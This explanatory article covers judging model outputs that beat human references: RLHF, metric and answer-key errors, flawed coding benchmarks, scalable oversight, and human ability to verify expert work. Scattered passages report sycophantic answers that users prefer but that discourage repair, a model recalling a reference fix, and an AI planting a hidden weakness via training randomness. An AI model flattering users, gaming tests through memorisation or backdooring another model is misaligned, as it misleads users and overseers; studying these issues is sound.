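# Evaluating model outputs that exceed the quality of human-written references

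## What does it mean for a model's output to be better than the human reference?

Researchers have long measured the quality of a language model's output, such as a translation or a piece of software, in two ways. They compare it with a reference, which is a person's answer to the same task, or they ask a person to rate it. The comparison works as long as the reference is better than the output, and the rating is useful as long as the rater can recognise good work. As of late 2026, neither condition holds reliably. Models write better than many of the people who wrote the references, and on some subjects they produce work that their raters could not have done and cannot fully check.

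A *reference* is the human-written text against which researchers score a model's output. It may be the answer key to an exam, a professional translation or a summary. Sometimes a program does the scoring, for example by counting how many words the output shares with the reference, and sometimes a person reads both texts and picks the better one. A *demonstration* is a human-written example that developers train a model to imitate. Developers often split one collection of texts, training on one part and holding back the rest as references. The *judge* is the person or other model that decides how good an output is.

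### How a model gets past its demonstrations

A model trained on demonstrations learns to predict, word by word, what the human writer would have put next. If it did this perfectly, it would reproduce the writer's mistakes as well as their skill. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a study of programs that learn to play video games, states that imitation cannot take a program significantly beyond human performance. The limit is a little looser for language models, because a model that imitates millions of writers can combine more knowledge than any single writer has. Even so, the training objective does not reward an answer for being better than the demonstration.

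Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does not require a person who can do the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed it on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The program learns by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model, and the person compares new clips as training continues.

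Applied to text, the reward model gives each output A a number r(A). The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a score about 0.85 higher for A predicts that people will pick A 70% of the time. Training fits the reward model's scores to the choices people made.

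Christiano and colleagues used 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. People can easily recognise a backflip, but they would find it very hard to steer the robot's joints through one by hand, and it is unclear how one would write a formula that rewards the movement. A program trained with RLHF is therefore limited by what people can recognise, which is often well beyond what they can do.

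### The summaries of 2020

In *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to English summaries of Reddit posts. Reddit users often end a long post with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), their own short summary. The team first trained models to imitate these summaries. About 80 hourly contractors then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Finally, the team trained the summarising models across a million practice summaries to score well with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained by imitation.

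Contractors compared the models' summaries of held-back posts with the TL;DRs that the posters had written, and preferred those of the 6.7-billion-parameter model 70% of the time (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, a rough measure of its size). They also preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human references, and to those of a model nine times its size that had learned by imitation alone. On news articles, which the team had not used for feedback training, contractors rated the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries above the human-written ones at equal length.

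Part of the win came from length. The contractors tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models' summaries drifted toward the maximum length the team allowed. After a correction for length, the 70% win rate fell to 65%. OpenAI also cautioned that its models had probably not reached human level, because neither set of references was the best that people could write. Posters write TL;DRs quickly, and contractors gave the models' summaries a perfect overall mark only 45% of the time. A win over a reference depends on the quality of both texts, so a weak reference can account for much of it.

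Raters routinely prefer newer models' outputs to human-written references. In *References Matter* (2025), three master's students in computational linguistics scored summaries of 48 documents without knowing which were human-written. Each document had four summaries from models and five from people, and the models' summaries typically scored higher.

### What the judge can still tell

Sometimes a model's output is better than the human reference, and a human judge can still tell. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI-written reviews of academic articles with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had singled out as unusually good. The AI reviews scored higher on every measure the two could construct. Former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of blind comparisons, according to Dolan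 (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. Evaluating reviews was part of these editors' job, so their preference is worth taking seriously. It is less clear how general the result is. King and Worthington cite two other recent comparisons whose results conflict with each other. At the medical journal BMJ Open, human reviewers of 119 articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, while two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria.

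Outputs are harder to judge when they are better than anything the judge could have written. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, is an example. In September 2024, doctors could still improve a model's answers by editing them, although the answers doctors wrote unaided scored lowest. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that by April 2025 two newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored the doctors without help. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, including its own. Its grades agreed with doctors' grades about as well as doctors agree with one another. This is somewhat reassuring, but a grader with the same blind spots as the model it grades could also pass that check. A doctor who could not have written the better answer may still notice a wrong dose in it. How often that happens has to be measured, because recognising good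 medical advice takes much of the same skill as giving it.

In harder cases still, no available expert can assess the output reliably. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had vetted the short statement of the theorem, and software checked the rest. There is no version for people to read, and a written one would run to some 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays Quanta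 magazine's prediction that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

Most work outside mathematics has no such checker. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) points out that a large output may also span so many specialisms that no single expert can verify all of it. Expert judgement can also be weak, for example on plans for future research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, let them discuss their disagreements, and kept only pairs on which the researchers felt strongly confident. Even for the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that a researcher would agree with the recorded verdict 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

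### Preferred, correct and useful

The word "better" also has several meanings. People may prefer the output, it may be correct where the reference is wrong, or it may leave its recipient better off. Recent mathematics shows how the last two can differ. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only once people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that people don't have enough attention for a flood of unreadable proofs. This may be too harsh, since a correct proof settles a question whether or not anyone enjoys reading it, but the proof teaches mathematicians little until someone understands it.

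In a study of personal advice, the answers people preferred were worse in the other two senses. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, took 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone described a quarrel and the community voted that the writer was in the wrong. Answers from 11 models contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases on average. The researchers then gave 804 people one such dilemma each, with either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the community. People who read the flattering answer rated its quality 9% higher, but when they imagined themselves in the writer's place, they were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. The preferred answer therefore contradicted the consensus and was likelier to leave the quarrel unrepaired. A Reddit vote is a rough stand-in for correctness, and the study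 measured only what people said they would do. But a second experiment, in which 800 people discussed their own real conflicts with a model, found the same pattern, with smaller effects on willingness to make amends.

In medicine, where the facts are firmer, people can still trust inaccurate answers and fail to benefit from correct ones. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as trustworthy and complete as doctors' answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to work through at home. Three models given the full scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group that mostly relied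 on web searches and what they already knew. Many left out symptoms, and many did not pick out the right suggestion when the model offered it. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions, but an evaluation that scored only the models' own answers would have missed this problem.

### Why the question matters for alignment

Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 to mean making good use of limited human attention. The emphasis has since moved from the supervisor's time to the supervisor's ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The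 term now also covers methods meant to keep supervision reliable when the model is more capable than its supervisor.

Alignment, the effort to make a model apply its abilities to the goals people choose, depends on methods that can detect flaws judges miss, because RLHF trains models on judges' preferences. Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains a flaw no judge notices. Judges pick each answer about half the time, so the reward model learns to give both the same score, and training does not steer the model away from the flaw. Tests that rely on the same judges also miss the flaw. If the flaw makes an answer more attractive, as flattery does, judges favour the flawed answer and training makes the flaw more common.

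This question matters more as AI systems take over research, including research on their own safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception, and the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers. They chose faults that public benchmarks can already measure, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks where its errors get past flawed human judgement.

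Researchers studying the problem need a way to check afterwards whether the supervisors were right. Bowman and colleagues therefore favour *sandwiching experiments*, in which novices supervise a model that knows more than they do, and researchers then check how well the novices did using experts or known answers. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists two common approaches, giving the weaker overseer more computing power and having capable models debate each other, and warns that these might not scale to superhuman systems.

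## What goes wrong when a better answer is scored against a worse one?

Programs called metrics do much of the routine scoring against references, because they are cheap to run and give the same result every time. Most of them give the highest possible score to a copy of the reference. A better output has to differ from the reference, and it usually loses points for the difference.

### Scoring by resemblance

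The oldest metrics still in wide use count shared words. BLEU, a metric for translation, measures what fraction of the output's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of these fractions and lowers the score of any output shorter than the reference. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, also measures what fraction of the reference the output covers. Researchers often report the harmonic mean of the two fractions, called the F1 score. *References Matter*, the study of human and model summaries described above, found ROUGE in 79% of recent conference papers on summarisation.

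Suppose two models translate the German sentence "Der Minister wird eventuell zurücktreten." The word "eventuell" means "possibly", but learners often confuse it with the English "eventually". A hurried translator has written the reference "The minister will eventually resign." One model makes the same mistake and writes "The minister will eventually quit." The other correctly writes "The minister may resign."

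| Translation | Words shared with the reference | ROUGE (single words, F1) | BLEU (one- and two-word sequences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister will eventually quit (wrong) | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| The minister may resign (correct) | 3 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

ROUGE scores the wrong translation higher because four of its five words appear in the five-word reference, while only three of the correct translation's four words do. BLEU widens the gap because it also counts word pairs. Three of the wrong translation's four pairs occur in the reference, so its score is √(4/5 × 3/4), or 0.77. Only one of the correct translation's three pairs does, which gives √(3/4 × 1/3), or 0.50. The penalty for being a word short lowers that to 0.39, about half the wrong translation's score.

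Learned metrics compare meanings instead of spellings. BERTScore turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and measures how close the output's words are to the reference's. BLEURT and COMET are networks trained on human ratings of text. COMET, a common choice in translation research, uses the source sentence as well as the output and the reference. These metrics would probably treat "quit" and "resign" as near equivalents, so a model would no longer lose points for choosing a synonym. It could still lose points for "may", because a sentence in which the minister may resign differs in meaning from the reference. COMET might detect the translator's mistake because it also uses the German source, but the faulty reference still affects its score.

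References also differ when nobody has made a mistake. *References Matter* scored people's summaries against other people's summaries of the same document. The human summaries averaged between 25 and 29 out of 100 on one version of ROUGE across three datasets. On one of the datasets, the best- and worst-scoring human summaries of a document were typically about 35 points apart on single-word ROUGE, while the outputs of different models were less than 20 points apart. The choice of reference can therefore matter more than the choice of model. The researchers also ranked the models 100 times, each time using one randomly drawn reference per document. The rankings from BLEU and ROUGE agreed only weakly to moderately across draws, while learned metrics gave steadier rankings.

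### When the answer key is wrong

Exams with a fixed key look safer, because an answer either matches the key or doesn't. But people write the keys, and some of the entries are wrong. Suppose a share e of the keys is wrong on an exam with k options per question, and a model's true accuracy is a. If the model's mistakes are independent of the key's and spread evenly over the wrong options, its expected score is

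score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/(k − 1)

The first term covers questions where the model and the key are both right, and the second covers those where they happen to pick the same wrong option. With four options, 10% of keys wrong and a true accuracy of 90%, the model scores 81.3%. A perfect model has a = 1, so the second term is zero and the model scores 1 − e, or 90%.

Errors in the key that are independent of the models' mistakes lower good models' scores and narrow the gaps between them, but on average they don't change the models' order. The order can change when a model makes the same mistakes as the key, either because it saw the key in training or because it learned the same misconception from the sources that the exam's writers used. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of the questions, so a perfect model scores 90%. A model that is right on 95% of the correctly keyed questions and gives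 the key's wrong answer on all the others scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.1, or 95.5%, although it is right on only 85.5% of the exam. At these rates, it would still beat the perfect model if it matched the key on just over 45% of the wrongly keyed questions.

Wrong answer keys matter most when models are nearly perfect. If answers are free-form numbers and the model's mistakes are independent of those in the keys, a wrong answer almost never matches a wrong key. A model that is right 99% of the time then scores about 94% on an exam with 5% of its keys wrong, and five out of six of the answers marked wrong are correct.

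GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, is scored against an answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) puts its share of invalid questions at about 5%. However, the corrected version used to test the paper's methods marks 88 of 997 questions as invalid, which is nearly 9%. "Invalid" covers ambiguous wording and faulty grading as well as wrong keys. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom among the models on the original questions and second from the top after the corrections. Strong models score so close together on GSM8K that a few bad questions can move a model many places.

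Having experts write the questions does not solve the problem. Specialists wrote and vetted the mathematics problems in FrontierMath, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If all those flags were right, a perfect model would have scored about 67%. The revised version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts. This is roughly what the formula predicts when errors in the key are unrelated to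 the models' errors.

### Tests that reject working code

Programming benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key. In SWE-bench, each task comes from a bug report in an open-source Python project. The model gets the report and the unfixed code, and its fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Those tests come from the human programmer's fix, so they can depend on details of that fix that aren't needed to repair the bug.

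OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, cites an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the remaining tasks had errors, and now labels the benchmark flawed. The estimate was probably too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found that 59.4% of the tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

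That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. The audit doesn't show how many of the other 362 tasks have faults, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a model tended to fail. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be in tasks that models pass.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required some detail of the human fix. In one task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the human programmer had added. The bug report never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses another name fails before the tests run. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description left out. One fix to the mathematics library SymPy addressed three separate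 bugs, but the task described only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI also found a real case of a model that had learned details of the reference solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly call for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A stronger programmer who had never seen Django's later code would have scored lower on this task. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the task, for at least some of the tasks.

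OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate review by human engineers marked 249. The best models still passed 80.3%. Even if they passed every sound task, at least 8 to 14 percentage points of that score must have come from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. On others, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix.

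Lenient tests are also a problem on SWE-bench Verified. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review fixes that the automated grader had scored as correct. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. The benchmark can therefore underrate a model on some tasks and overrate it on others, and its total score does not show which error is larger.

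### How often the reference is the weaker text

Human ratings of summaries show rough parity between human references and models, with Claude somewhat ahead. *References Matter* reports average ratings from 1 to 5 for four models and a group of human writers on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The models scored higher than the human writers in nine of the 16 comparisons, mostly by small margins. The largest lead was 0.21 of a point, for Claude 3.5 on coherence. On factual consistency, which matters most if the summary is to serve as a standard of correctness, only GPT-4o beat the human average, and Llama 3 fell 0.34 below it. These were 2024 models, one of them quite small, so newer ones may do better.

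Translation has a longer record, because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares systems every year and often includes human translations. In 2025 professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and, for most language pairs, gave it a score out of 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the human references reached the top group of systems for only six of 15 language pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it for 14. The organisers deliberately chose difficult texts where they had enough to choose from, so easy sentences don't explain the models' lead. Automatic scores did not predict the human ratings well. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human annotators placed it considerably below the best.

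The 2026 results went the other way. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, analysed human ratings for 16 language pairs and found that translations people had written from scratch ranked first among 44 systems. Post-edited translations, which people had made by correcting machine output, ranked eighth or second, depending on whether scores are averaged over passages or whole documents. These human versions existed for only six of the 16 pairs, and annotators rated different systems on different passages, so the ranking doesn't compare the systems on equal terms. It does show that human references have not permanently fallen behind. Their quality depends on who wrote them and on the texts. The 2025 results, though, show that organisers can't count on a reference being better than every output, even when they commission translations for the test.

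### Repairing the references

One repair is to collect several references for each task, so that a correct output has more chances to match. Suppose a second translator adds "The minister may step down" to the example above. ROUGE can combine references by taking the best match or the average. With the best match, the mistranslation still scores 0.80 from the faulty reference and the correct translation still scores 0.67. With the average, the mistranslation falls to 0.60 and the correct translation scores higher. More references therefore help if most of them are right and the metric doesn't score each output only against its best-matching reference.

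In practice the gain is modest. *References Matter* found that metrics tended to agree better with human ratings with more references, but on model-written summaries the agreement was weak or absent. The evidence from translation is mixed. Kanojia and colleagues cite 2020 work by Freitag and co-authors, who found that ordinary references favour stilted, translation-like wording and that paraphrasing the references changes how metrics rank systems. They also cite a 2020 study by Mathur and co-authors in which reference quality made little difference to how well metrics agreed with people.

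Correcting the answer key is more direct because it removes the error itself, but the errors are hard to find. Reviewers tend to check the questions that strong models fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. This finds questions where the model is right and the key is wrong, but it misses those where both are wrong in the same way. The corrected benchmark may therefore overrate models that share the misconceptions of whoever wrote the key.

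Truong and colleagues use statistics to find bad questions. On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the exam should do better than models that do badly. If the weaker models do better, the answer key may be wrong, and an expert reviews the question. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. But the method relies on models giving different answers. When every model answers correctly and a faulty key marks them all wrong, there is no variation to analyse, and this becomes more common as models improve. Someone also has to decide whether the key or the model is right, which can take a specialist hours on a FrontierMath problem.

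The third repair is to let models write the references. WMT (2026) told participants in that year's automatic scoring task that any references would be machine translations that people had corrected, or that software had selected and reviewed. Kanojia and colleagues built a set of the second kind by having seven models translate 3,277 documents, with up to five prompts per model. They scored about 80,000 candidate translations with three metrics that need no reference. A selection program then picked one candidate per document, and GPT-5.5 repaired a few of the weakest.

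The first round of selections included about 145 documents in the wrong language. The metrics had given high scores to fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. For one film dialogue, a Russian translation had the best score on all three metrics, although the instructions asked for Kazakh. The researchers ran a language detector and subtracted points for the wrong language, which removed every such case. This worked because software can identify a language fairly reliably, but no equally simple check exists for a subtle mistranslation.

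In human ratings released after the researchers had finished, the reference averaged 81.4 out of 100 where the program had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini. That was no more than about two points behind any of the six strongest systems in the competition. The reference averaged 65.2 where the program had kept a translation by one of the smaller open models, which put it between 14 and 17 points behind all six. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same on both groups of documents (82.8 and 82.5), so the second group was no harder. The program often chose a poor translation over a good one because the metrics that guided it match human preferences only 56–58% of the time when comparing two translations of the same passage, compared with 50% by chance.

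These uneven references still ranked systems well. The researchers scored 30 systems by how many character sequences their translations shared with the machine-made references, then compared the resulting order with the order from human ratings. The agreement was 0.83, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. References that people had written from scratch gave 0.82 on the same passages. A flawed reference can evidently rank systems well when its faults lower all their scores about equally, as independent errors in an answer key do. But this test used only one simple metric and covered only the six language pairs that had a human reference for comparison.

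Models also tend to score better against machine-made references that they wrote themselves. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the set and ranked first when scored against it, but human raters ranked it eighth. The researchers limited the problem by capping each system's share of the references at a quarter. They also recorded which model wrote each reference, so that others can exclude a model's own work when testing it.

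Evaluators can also give the reference less weight or drop it. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) instructed its model judge to check each translation against the source and not to penalise legitimate differences from the reference. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a model judge to score translations without a reference. The judge ranked post-edited machine translation first and human translations written from scratch in the middle. The paper suggests that the judge might be rewarding polish or marking down translators who depart from the structure of the source. Human raters put the from-scratch translations first, which favours the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the judge penalised good translations for departing from the source's structure, much as BLEU penalises them for departing from the reference's wording.

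## Can people judge work they could not have produced?

Without a reference, an evaluator has to judge the output on its own merits. If the evaluator is a person who could not have written the output, trusting their verdict means assuming that checking work is easier than doing it. RLHF relies on the same assumption, which held in the backflip experiment.

### Why checking should be easier than producing

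The idea is best supported in mathematics and computing. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but a computer can confirm a proposed pair in a split second. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei adds sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve but only moments to check. His other examples include a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though a visitor can quickly see whether it works.

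NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of those it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, although nobody has proved it. Even a proof would not show that checking is easier in general, because NP leaves out problems whose solutions are hard to check. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Checking is harder in this case because a programmer can stick to code they understand, while the checker has to deal with whatever the programmer wrote.

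Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment research, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking work is easier than producing it in most human fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. Employers assess their staff in far less time than the staff spend working, and a company that couldn't do this would promote and fire people more or less at random. If research is similar, AI systems could do most of the research on alignment while people focus on checking it.

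Academic peer review is the closest of these examples to that plan. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. When the conference had separate committees judge the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Chance could account for much of that agreement, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The reviewers are also researchers, and many could have written a similar paper. Peer review therefore shows that checking work takes less time than producing it, but not that it takes less skill, which would also have to be true for people to judge work they could not have done.

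### What a buyer cannot see

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks most work is hard to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he describes this as his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper on RLHF. As evidence, he says that if he picked a random object in his house, such as the refrigerator or the desk chair, and researched it in depth, he would expect to find faults that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He did not notice them when he bought it, so the manufacturer had no incentive to fix them. Wentworth expects research by AI systems to go wrong in the same way, because the people who commission it won't know which faults to look for.

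Nobody seems to have carried out this survey of household goods. One commenter on the post reports the opposite experience, mostly finding good points they hadn't suspected when they learn more about popular products. Wentworth's other examples are stronger. Someone who buys a large chunk of code from a contractor wants to know that it does the job and has no security holes. Software can prove such things, but writing down precisely what the code should do can take as much work as writing the code. A biology paper may not contain enough information for any reader to tell whether its main result is right. If 100 workers build a product that one bad part would ruin, the product's failure doesn't show whose part was bad.

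Leike accepts some exceptions of this kind. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need laboratory equipment to check whether a pill contains what the label lists, and poor products often flood the market. A reviewer who is afraid to run a piece of code may find it easier to rewrite the code than to find a hidden flaw in it. An AI system could also plant a secret weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in that model's training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this method would miss the weakness.

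The two sides are partly addressing different questions. A shopper who overlooks a refrigerator's faults would still find it far harder to build a better one, so Wentworth's household examples are compatible with checking being easier than producing. But a supervisor has to notice the flaws, and the fact that doing the work would have been even harder doesn't help with that.

Leike is right about tasks where the judge can run a test that covers everything that matters, such as checking a sudoku, a pair of prime factors or a proof in Lean. Wentworth is right where faults appear late or only in rare circumstances, as security holes do, or where the judge needs specialist knowledge to know what to look for. Many outputs are easy to check in one respect and hard in another. A visitor to a website can see that its buttons work, but not that it stores passwords unprotected.

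### Physics problems and proofs

Research on expertise gives some idea of how much judges miss in practice. Here, an *expert* is a judge trained to do the task well unaided, and a *novice* is a judge without that training.

Novices and experts notice different things before they start looking for errors. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike, such as those with blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students grouped problems that called for the same law of physics, such as conservation of energy, even when the objects were different. When they repeated the task, people in both groups sorted the problems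 in nearly the same way as they had the first time, so a novice's judgement can be consistent without being well founded.

In a follow-up, Chi and colleagues wrote problems that involved the same objects but different physics. One student who had completed a mechanics course put two problems under conservation of energy because their wording mentioned energy, although solving both required conservation of momentum.

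These samples were small, and the divide may be less sharp than it appears. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, report contrasting findings from three introductory classes. Sorting problems is also different from finding errors, but a judge who mistakes a momentum problem for an energy problem will probably check the solution against the wrong law.

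Studies of proofs directly test how well people find errors. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduates four short arguments by other students. Each argument was supposed to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too, but only one succeeded. On first reading, the undergraduates gave 15 correct verdicts out of 32, about as many as they would have got by guessing. They were wrong in 8 cases and unsure in the other 9.

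One of the failed arguments amounted to setting n = 3m and deriving n² = 9m² = 3(3m²). The algebra is correct, but it proves the converse of the theorem, that n² is a multiple of 3 whenever n is. Only two of the eight students rejected this argument at first. One student who accepted it called it the easiest of the four to understand.

Only two students identified the converse as the problem, and they were the only two who had proved the theorem earlier in the interview. This suggests that judging a proof draws on the ability to produce one, though two students is a very small sample. One of them also wrongly saw the same mistake in another argument, apparently because she had made it in her own first attempt.

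The students were better at catching local errors. Five of them commented on lines such as n² = 9n², in which one letter stood for two different numbers. They also grew suspicious of steps they couldn't follow. One argument went straight from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. One student tried to fill in the missing steps, failed, and decided that it was not a proof. Six of the eight students eventually rejected it.

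Time and questions improved the students' verdicts. By the end of the interviews, in which their own instructor prompted them to explain their thinking, 26 of the 32 verdicts were right (81%). The improvement came mainly from the number of unsure verdicts falling from nine to none. The *false approval rate*, the share of flawed outputs that a judge accepts, fell only from 8 in 24 to 6 in 24. An unsure judge can reject the work or ask for an explanation, as a commenter on Wentworth's post points out, whereas a judge who is wrongly satisfied does neither.

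*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) compared 18 first-year students with 12 research mathematicians and tracked their eye movements as they read six arguments. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes, but the students did not. Inglis and Alcock did not score overall accuracy because the validity of the other three arguments is debatable and the mathematicians disagreed about them.

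Total reading times did not differ significantly between the students and the mathematicians, and both groups spent about six minutes looking at formulae, so the students were not simply careless. The mathematicians spent longer on the words, which explain how the steps of an argument connect. They also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which suggests they were checking whether each line followed from the one before.

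### Translation

Researchers have compared how different judges rate machine translations. Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defines parity as no statistically significant difference between people's quality scores for a system's translations and their scores for human translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time. A result like this can mean that the translations are equally good, or that the judges cannot see the difference.

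*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) reports an experiment in which professional translators compared machine translations from Chinese with human ones. When they judged how well single sentences conveyed the Chinese, they showed no clear preference, choosing the human version in 86 of 189 cases (46%), leaving out ties. When they judged whole documents, they chose it in 104 of 178 (58%). Professionals made both sets of judgments, so expertise alone was not enough to reveal the difference.

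Some translation errors can't be seen by reading one sentence at a time. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while Microsoft's system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

Expertise also mattered. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) showed each sentence with its neighbours to two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology. For texts originally written in Chinese, both groups ranked the human translation above Microsoft's. The gap was nearly three times as large in the professionals' rankings as in the researchers', and only the professionals' preference was statistically significant. Five judges are not many, but Toral and colleagues cite a similar finding from a study covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers rated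 machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little when they edited them.

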